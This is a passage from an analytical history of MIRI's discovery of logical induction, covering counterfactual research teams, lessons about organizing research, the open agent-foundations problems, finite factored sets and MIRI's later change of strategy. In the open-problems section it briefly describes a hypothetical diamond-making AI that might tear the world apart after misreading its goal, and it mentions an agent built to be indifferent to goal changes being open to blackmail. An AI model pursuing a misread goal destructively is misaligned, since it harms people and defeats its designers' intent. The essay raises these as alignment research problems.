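A team without Taylor would have had the criterion but perhaps no proof that anything satisfies it. They would soon have found the trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise, and might even have concluded that the criterion was impossible to satisfy. Forecasting researchers were in a similar position from 1985, when Dawid published his self-defeating event, until 1998, when Foster and Vohra published a way around it.

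MIRI would probably not have been stuck for so long. Christiano had suggested using a fixed-point theorem at an earlier MIRI workshop, where he, Yudkowsky and two others used it to get around Tarski's theorem by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Since Christiano and Fallenstein were available, losing Taylor would most likely have caused a short delay. An equally able group with no connection to them would have run a real risk of giving up.

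### If the team had worked on only one problem

A team could have made the unifying observation only if it had two things to unify. A team that cared only about frequencies could have stopped in January 2016, when Garrabrant passed the stronger Benford test, and would have had a theory of online learning with late answers. That problem would not have forced them to consider a trader who makes no forecasts and profits from the prices of A, B and "A or B".

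Researchers who cared only about coherence would have tried to improve Demski's prior. One possible result is the prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a 2018 post about how someone could manipulate a reasoner with true theorems. It models nature as announcing randomly chosen sentences one at a time. Any undecided sentence could come next, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing it, and the same applies to its negation. Nobody can therefore push the probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 by choosing which theorems to prove. The probabilities also converge. This solves a real problem about coherence, but it doesn't guarantee that each possible value of a remote digit of π gets a probability of 10%.

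In either case, the most likely result is a different theory. But such a narrow team is somewhat artificial, because most people who worked seriously on logical uncertainty would have come across both problems. Savage and Hacking had raised them by 1967, and one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers read both goals into a paper that met only one.

### If online-learning specialists had tried

Specialists would have handled the mathematics of prices and traders more easily than MIRI did, and some would have known defensive forecasting, but they probably would not have started on the problem. The reviews that Soares answered in 2016 are good evidence of this, because they show how specialists reacted to the frequency half of the problem. One reviewer thought the setting of unbounded delays "far too general to be analyzable theoretically or useful practically". Another wanted the forecaster to have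 contextual information about each question, and considered the existing framework for delayed feedback entirely sufficient.

Following these suggestions would have led away from logical induction, though they are sensible for most applications. Soares wanted a forecaster for one long list of all computations, so a specialist who made the problem more tractable would have removed much of what made it about mathematics.

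On their own, the specialists would most likely have produced no theory of this kind. If someone had asked them to price all logical sentences so that no fast trader could exploit the prices, they might have found the existence proof sooner than MIRI did. They would still have needed a logician's help to decide what an unprovable sentence is worth.

### If philosophers of probability had tried

Philosophers had known the question longest and knew the Dutch book argument best, so they already had the idea of a gambler. The steps they might have missed are the limit on computing time, the move from a single moment to an endless sequence of bets, and the construction of a market. The strongest evidence is that nobody in the field took all three steps in the 49 years after Hacking's proposal. As late as 2018, the philosopher Robbie Williams was developing a theory in which a person's probabilities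 must respect what is possible from that person's own point of view, much as Hacking had suggested.

They had little reason to go further. A philosopher who wants to know whether a person's beliefs are reasonable today gains nothing from a theorem about what happens in the limit, and most theories of rationality don't require computability. Without collaborators from other fields, philosophers would most likely have kept producing weaker coherence conditions like these. A single complexity theorist could have changed that, since Eells had already described the measure he was missing.

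## Which lessons about organizing such research survive

Philosophers and online-learning specialists would each probably have missed part of logical induction, so the way MIRI organized its research may deserve some of the credit. But it is hard to tell from one success which of MIRI's practices helped, since much of what it did before the discovery in February 2016 probably made no difference.

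*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn from events too rare for statistics. An organization can study the one event more closely, noticing more of its details and considering several interpretations. It can also simulate experience by examining near misses and imagining how things might have gone. March and colleagues assess both strategies for reliability and validity. Learning is reliable if people arrive at a stable account that they share, and valid if the account helps them understand and predict events. Learning can be reliable without being valid, as it would be if everyone at MIRI mistakenly agreed that its method led to logical induction.

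Close study also creates a problem of its own. Each new detail in Garrabrant's history suggests another lesson, so the lessons multiply while the number of successes stays at one. A lesson deserves some confidence if it meets four conditions:

1. The team had adopted the practice before the discovery.
2. The result plausibly depended on the practice, through a step that one can name.
3. The lesson is more than a wish for the same luck. "Live near Demski" is not advice.
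4. Other cases support it, preferably counting the people who followed the practice and found nothing.

Evidence from failures is the hardest to get, because people rarely write histories of research that led nowhere.

### Problems that an idea can fail

The Benford test replaced the vague aim of an algorithm that "reasons well about mathematics" with a clear requirement that the algorithm's probabilities for random-looking sentences approach the right frequency. Garrabrant's group failed the test for about six months, and knew it was failing because the requirement was clear.

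MIRI valued this kind of feedback well before the discovery. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015), held in his second week as director, a reader asked how MIRI could work without concrete feedback. Soares replied that mathematics provides it, since feedback hardly gets more concrete than "your idea provably doesn't work". As an example, he said that the philosopher Stuart Armstrong had defined an agent meant to be indifferent to changes in its goals, and Fallenstein had found a way to blackmail it.

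He also pointed to Kolmogorov's work on probability, Shannon's on information, and Church and Turing's on computation, each of which turned a loose notion into exact definitions. In 2016 Soares added results from MIRI itself. Critch had shown that programs that are not copies of each other can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. Taylor, Fallenstein and Jan Leike had found a large class of strategies for players who learn to predict one another, in which each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. These examples support the practice, but Soares chose them because they were successes.

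An exact problem can also be the wrong one. Gaifman's condition on general claims was exact, but no computable method could meet it. Garrabrant's algorithm of March 2015 passed the Benford test, yet he disliked it and soon noticed that its probabilities for a single sentence might never converge. If he had stopped there, he would have published a minor paper. Instead he made the problem harder, first by requiring convergence and later by strengthening the test. The lesson that survives is to state an exact problem and to replace it when an unsatisfying solution passes. This lesson has the best support of the candidates, because one can trace its effect step by step over a year and a half.

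The aim of joining two incompatible partial solutions also meets the first two conditions easily. The team had published that goal by October 2015, and the unifying observation was an answer to it. But its success may have depended on luck, because Garrabrant could not have known that one simple requirement covered both of his goals. A team can hold two good theories for a long time without finding what unites them, as physicists have with quantum theory and general relativity for most of a century.

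Garrabrant worked this way again when he later tried to combine reasoning about time with reasoning about abstraction, which led to a new theory, finite factored sets. The practice looks like a good way to choose a problem, because a conflict between two working methods shows that something is missing and roughly where. But both cases involve the same person, and nobody knows how often the practice succeeds.

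### Writing early and writing long

MIRI's research forum was running by the spring of 2015, and Garrabrant relied heavily on posting there to motivate himself. The institute took the forum seriously. When Soares listed the measures by which MIRI judged its success, he put the number of forum posts directly after a joke about the number of friendly AIs produced. Progress on the core problems came near the end of the list, and he called it "a very fuzzy metric".

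The forum had one clear success. Garrabrant posted his general definition of inductive coherence and asked whether anything satisfied it. A proof, mainly by Fallenstein, followed within weeks. But Fallenstein worked at MIRI and could have heard the question in conversation. Demski's comments on the failed Solomonoff approach improved an example without changing the result. Nothing on the forum seems to have led directly to the gamblers of February 2016.

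Writing may have helped Garrabrant more than it helped his readers. In a 2021 interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he described a typical day of research and said that he often has new thoughts as a result of writing something up. The evidence supports writing regularly for someone who works as he does. There is much weaker evidence that a forum spreads problems to people who can solve them.

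Soares drew a different lesson about writing. When asked in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, he said it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals, including "Logical Induction". MIRI had only seven full-time researchers, and the paper occupied much of the team for six months. The writing came after the discovery, so it cannot have contributed to it.

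It did contribute to the theory, however. Someone at MIRI said in the same session that the paper went through several rounds of writing and review that refined the terminology, the theorem statements and even the proof techniques. Many of the properties that make the criterion convincing may date from those months. MIRI had also seen the problems a hastier paper could have. An outside reviewer of the work on unbounded delays found gaps in the proof of a central lemma, and Taylor had to write clarifications afterwards.

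Soares's regret therefore fails the test as a general lesson. The case better supports a narrower one, that a team can circulate a short statement of a definition and its main proof before it writes the full paper. MIRI could have done so in March 2016, but held back at least partly because it was unsure whether to publish at all.

### Meeting people and sharing an office

Garrabrant and Demski met at a LessWrong meetup before they started the Los Angeles MIRIx group, so the MIRIx program wasn't responsible for their meeting. It gave them a reason to keep working together, and it may have led to their visit to MIRI in August 2014. The meetup did introduce them, but hundreds of other such meetups led to nothing similar. The advice to "run local groups" therefore comes close to advising people to run many groups, each with a small chance of a similar result.

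That can still be sensible if supporting a group costs little, and MIRI pays only basic expenses. MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which Demski posted in 2019, argues for more groups by comparing the alignment problem to a solid iron cube one meter wide. About 150 people together are strong enough to lift the cube, but only about ten can get their hands on it. MIRI's researchers did not want to be the only people with access to the problem. When MIRI announced the guide, it named a group about to start in Irvine, one restarting in Seattle and a third in Vancouver. No other MIRIx group is known to have had a part in a result as important as logical induction.

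The guide also advises anyone founding a group to begin with one or two other people and add newcomers slowly. In any five minutes of discussion, most of the talking should be between two people, a "transmitter" who tries to convey an idea and a "receiver" who helps to draw it out. The receiver should restate the idea, write it down as formally as possible, ask where it leads, and look for fatal flaws only once the idea is clear. Fewer than half of the meetings, ideally fewer than a third, should center on existing material.

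For the research itself, MIRI recommends in its guide that people list what confuses them, choose the most interesting question and restate it until it becomes something definitely true or false. According to the guide, this "resembles how much of the progress at MIRI happens". The advice fits the story of Garrabrant and Demski well, as one would expect, because Demski helped to write the guide. One reader tried something similar at a meetup in Paris. His lecture on machine learning had failed to engage people, so he asked a question he was curious about and got his best discussion of the year. His experience is some evidence that the method improves conversations, but it doesn't show that the method leads to better theorems.

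The case for a shared office is stronger. Taylor's lemma helped Garrabrant in January 2016, and her idea about continuity turned his observation into a theorem on the day he made it. Luck determined which lemma would be useful, but MIRI could reasonably expect that people with different tools could sometimes help one another. MIRI had brought these people together only recently. In June 2015 its research team had three people, with Taylor due to join in August, and Garrabrant did not arrive full time until December. Steinhardt's experience outside MIRI also supports the practice, since he made progress when a problem needed several tools that were each rare in its field.

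Garrabrant later gave evidence on the other side. When Filan asked what most helped his research, he answered that "isolation has been pretty good actually". He had spent the previous year thinking mostly alone. He said he had previously made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him, and that although colleagues provide useful feedback, ideas may flow less freely around them.

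The two accounts are compatible if framing a problem and finishing a proof need different conditions. Garrabrant was working alone when he found the unifying requirement, and he and Taylor together proved that a market could satisfy it. An office of specialists is most useful to someone who already has an exact question. MIRI's office also lacked a specialist in the most relevant subject, the theory of betting against forecasts.

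### Paying for dull results and asking outsiders

MIRI offered Garrabrant a contract in 2015, when his main achievement on the problem was an algorithm he considered ugly. If his pay had depended on the opinion of outside experts, the project might have ended there, since even the later, better partial results did little to impress them. So the discovery depended on funding that continued while the results were unimpressive.

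Most of the money came from individual donors, who had no expert reviews to consult. MIRI raised about $1.6 million in 2015, of which only $167,000 came from grants and nearly all the rest from individuals. The $500,000 from Open Philanthropy came after the theory existed, so it cannot have paid for the discovery.

But almost every failed project also goes through an unimpressive stage, so a funder who ignores poor reviews will keep paying for all of them. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2017 and 2019, and nothing as important as logical induction followed. Still, the case shows that reviews of preliminary papers are a poor basis, on their own, for ending support. Soares's deadline of five years for a major result was a better criterion, because it gave the researchers time for unsuccessful attempts and the donors a date on which to judge the results.

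One critic, unwilling to wait, argued in a comment on MIRI's October 2016 fundraising appeal that the academics were unimpressed, that other signs of quality were thin, and that Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after enormous effort, including about a hundred hours of one person's time. The critic then bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would not be more favorable, and lost. The loss doesn't show that the critic had misjudged the partial results, because the bet was about the funder's opinion, which a single anonymous reviewer did much to change.

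In 2015 Soares answered a related objection, that no particular team is likely to solve problems of this kind. He agreed that the odds were low and concluded that donors should fund several teams. His conclusion is sound if each team costs little compared with the value of a solution, and if the teams differ enough that they won't all fail for the same reason.

The remaining candidate is the lesson that researchers should ask specialists in fields with ready-made tools. MIRI did too little of this, so its success can't count in favor of the practice. The argument for it rests on an imagined alternative, in which someone who knew defensive forecasting told the team in 2015 that a gambler can test probabilities and that a forecaster can defend against him.

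Specialists gave MIRI mixed advice in 2016. One reviewer told Soares that the existing framework for delayed feedback would have been "completely sufficient" for the paper on unbounded delays. Soares replied that MIRI cared about the subtle differences. Both were partly right, the reviewer because the notation was needlessly strange and Soares because the problem was unusual. Specialists tend to turn a vague question into a familiar one, so the team would have gained most by asking late, with an exact question such as "Can prices always be set so that a continuous trader gains nothing?", although once it had that question, it needed less than a day to answer it.

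MIRI's guide, by contrast, warns against research that consists of reading "lots of papers". That is reasonable advice for beginners who feel they must study everything before they start thinking, but it would not have helped this team find Vovk's work.

| Practice | Verdict | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a vague aim into an exact problem, and revise it | Survives | Groups that stay informal answer as many of their original questions |
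| Aim to join two incompatible partial solutions | Survives as a way to choose problems | In a list of such attempts drawn up in advance, almost all stall |
| Post work in progress | Weak support, mainly for the writer's benefit | Researchers who post regularly finish no more than similar ones who don't |
| Limit the time spent on writing up | Fails as a general rule | Already doubtful; a clear case would be short papers that nobody could check or use |
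| Run local groups | Unproven but cheap | Productive pairs nearly always meet in other ways |
| Put different specialists in one office | Survives for finishing proofs | Distant colleagues supply missing lemmas just as quickly |
| Keep paying through unimpressive stages | True here, but no help in choosing projects | Projects with poor early reviews almost never recover |
| Consult specialists elsewhere | Plausible, without support from MIRI's success | Specialists given exact questions rarely recognize a known theorem |

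### The five open problems

A research method that works should produce more than one success. In June 2015 Soares said that he would be thrilled by concrete progress within five years on any one topic in MIRI's research agenda. He later listed five problems as his target in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*. The list closely follows the topics that he and Fallenstein had set out in the 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, so he did not tailor it to the result.

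| Problem | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reason well, given enough time, about unproved mathematical statements | Largely solved by logical induction |
| Find the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal | Open |
| Learn about an environment while being part of it | Partial results |
| Identify what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world | Open |
| Reason about the behavior of smarter reasoners | Partly solved, for a reasoner's own later beliefs |

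Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the five, or maybe three, without saying which. Reasoning about mathematics is obviously one. The best candidate for another is reasoning about smarter reasoners, because of the self-trust theorem. By a classical result in logic, a system that proves "whatever my future self proves is true" is inconsistent. A logical inductor can safely hold a weaker belief, roughly that a statement is probably true if its future self is confident of it. But its future self is the same program with more time to compute, so the theorem doesn't explain how to trust a reasoner that someone else built differently.

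Decision-making has proved harder. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy should recognize that if it cooperates, the other will too, and likewise if it defects. But the program is deterministic, so one of these cases is logically impossible, and the program has to reason sensibly about it anyway. Logical induction can assign probabilities to both cases while the answer is unknown, but it guarantees little about the consequences of an action the program never takes, because bets on them never pay out. In 2016 MIRI's staff reported early models of agents that learn sensible beliefs about their own actions, but there is still no general theory.

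A reasoner that learns about its environment from the inside has to cope with a world larger than itself. Soares explained that Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty because its reasoner is bigger than its environment. Reflective oracles allow several equally powerful reasoners to model one another, and the 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth still builds on them. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel began to develop infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs by sets of probability distributions so that a reasoner does not need an exact model of everything around it. These results are substantial, but they cover only parts of the problem.

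Researchers have made the least progress on the question of what a goal refers to. Soares illustrated it with a machine built to make diamond. The machine models the world as made of atoms, and its designers give it a point for every carbon atom bonded to four others. Later it discovers that atoms have nuclei, and has to work out that "carbon" means an atom whose nucleus has six protons. If it decides instead that none of these objects is true carbon, it may tear the world apart looking for some. There is no generally accepted method for carrying a goal from one model to the next.

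In 2015 Soares asked for progress on only one topic in five years, and MIRI met that standard early. He also hoped for what he called "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, a far more ambitious target that MIRI missed. AIXI is Hutter's definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalized version would be part of that world, and it would show in principle how to build a machine that, with unlimited computing power, reliably pursues a given goal. Soares called the timeline "pretty wildly optimistic", so missing it is weak evidence about the method. Still, the two outcomes together give a fair picture of the method's reach, since it produced one important part of the theory quickly but not the rest.

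### What Garrabrant did next

Garrabrant's later work shows whether his habits led anywhere else. He told Filan that he had spent at least three years on a family of loops in decision theory. A person choosing a move in a game imagines what will happen next. The imagined future influences the choice, and the choice influences the real future, so cause and effect seem to form a circle. Garrabrant hoped to remove the circle by treating the imagined future as a coarser version of the real one, since a coarser version comes no later than the detailed one.

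His theory of finite factored sets describes a situation by a finite set of possibilities and a way to break that set into independent questions. A factorization is a collection of nontrivial partitions of the set such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one possibility. For two coins, the possibilities are HH, HT, TH and TT. One factorization uses the questions of how the first coin landed and how the second landed, and another uses how the first landed and whether the two match. Either pair of answers identifies a single possibility.

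The theory then derives an order in time from these factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If the two coins are the factors, each coin's history contains only that coin, while the history of "they match" contains both. Each coin therefore comes before the match.

Data can help choose between factorizations. Suppose the coins are independent, and the first lands heads 60% of the time and the second 70%. They match with probability 0.7 when the first lands heads and 0.3 when it lands tails. "First coin" and "match" are therefore dependent, so they can't be the independent sources from which everything else follows. The frequencies support the ordinary account, in which the match is a consequence of how the coins land.

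This is relevant to what goals refer to as well as to time. Philosophers have long asked why "blue" is a better concept than an artificial one whose meaning switches on a certain date. Garrabrant thought he had a proof of concept for deriving the difference from raw data, although he said he had found it by accident while working on something else.

The theory is original and exact, but it hasn't settled any of the five problems and supports only some of the candidate lessons. Garrabrant started from dissatisfaction with a theory of agents he had already finished, Cartesian frames, because it took as basic something he thought he should be able to derive. He worked on this mostly alone, and he did not start with a test that an algorithm could pass or fail. Demski, by contrast, has continued to build on logical induction, and Garrabrant thought nobody took it more seriously.

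### MIRI changes course

The group that discovered logical induction did not stay together for long. By October 2016 half of MIRI's research team had begun work on a separate machine-learning agenda led by Taylor, who left the institute in 2017. MIRI's later record is therefore not a clean test of whether the same way of organizing research would work again.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep the results of its newer research private by default. He worried that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to think freely without first asking what they could publish. Garrabrant and Demski continued to publish most of their work. In December 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders had lost confidence in the private program because it had made too little progress, and that they were winding it down.

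The public work produced two new theories in about the same years, but differences between the two programs make the comparison a poor test of openness. They had different people and different problems, and the private one involved far more software engineering. Secrecy may have done harm, or the private program may have rested on worse ideas, and outsiders can't tell which because the program was secret.

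MIRI's strategy statement of January 2024 went further. EA Crux Project's *Technical AI Safety Research* quotes its conclusion that alignment research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" without policies to slow AI development. MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in June 2024 it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt. Soares had once been more confident in MIRI's method, but he now believed it could not deliver soon enough. That judgment is as much about speed as about the method, since one good theorem every ten years may be respectable progress in mathematics but too slow to help someone who expects a catastrophe before then.

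The research continues on a small scale outside the institute. The 2025 work on grains of truth and the 2026 paper by Mercier and colleagues address questions close to MIRI's old agenda, and "Math for AI safety" presented such problems to mathematicians in 2026. The wider field of AI safety has grown much faster. EA Crux Project counts more than 500 dedicated safety researchers, many at companies that build AI, whereas MIRI had seven full-time researchers in the autumn of 2016. Most of the field now studies existing AI models and does little work on the theory of ideal reasoning.

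### A method that rarely works, or a lucky result

This record could mean that MIRI's method works, but rarely. It could also mean that the same people would have done about as well with any method, and that 2016 was mostly luck. A rough calculation shows that the record alone is little help in distinguishing these explanations.

Suppose that a method that rarely works gives a group a 30% chance of a result this important in any five years, and that without it the same people would have a 10% chance. These figures are only for illustration. The decade from 2014 to 2024 contains two five-year periods, one with such a result and one without. The probability of exactly one success is

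2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the method works, and
2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it makes no difference.

The record favors the method by 7 to 3. Someone who began with no opinion should now be 70% confident in it, which is a real change but far from proof.

Even this calculation is too generous to MIRI's method for most people, who have heard of it only because it once succeeded. For them, the calculation must assume at least one success, which has a probability of 0.51 if the method works and 0.19 if it doesn't. Given at least one success, the probability of exactly one is 0.42/0.51, or about 82%, if the method works and 0.18/0.19, or about 95%, if it doesn't, so the record slightly favors luck. Soares can use the more favorable calculation because he named MIRI's problems and a deadline before the success.

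The changes at MIRI make the second period less informative. If that period's failure doesn't count because the institute had largely stopped working in the old way, Soares's evidence rises to 3 to 1. But a defender of the method who discounts every later disappointment for that reason can't also count finite factored sets as a success.

The details of the discovery are better evidence than the count. Garrabrant failed an exact test, passed it in a way he disliked, made it stricter and looked for a common solution, with each step leading to the next. Luck alone would not produce that sequence, so the method probably contributed. But the discovery also depended on much else, including two goals that happened to have a simple common form and a colleague who had just used the right theorem. The method therefore more likely works rarely than not at all, and a group that adopted it today should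 expect to spend years without a comparable result.
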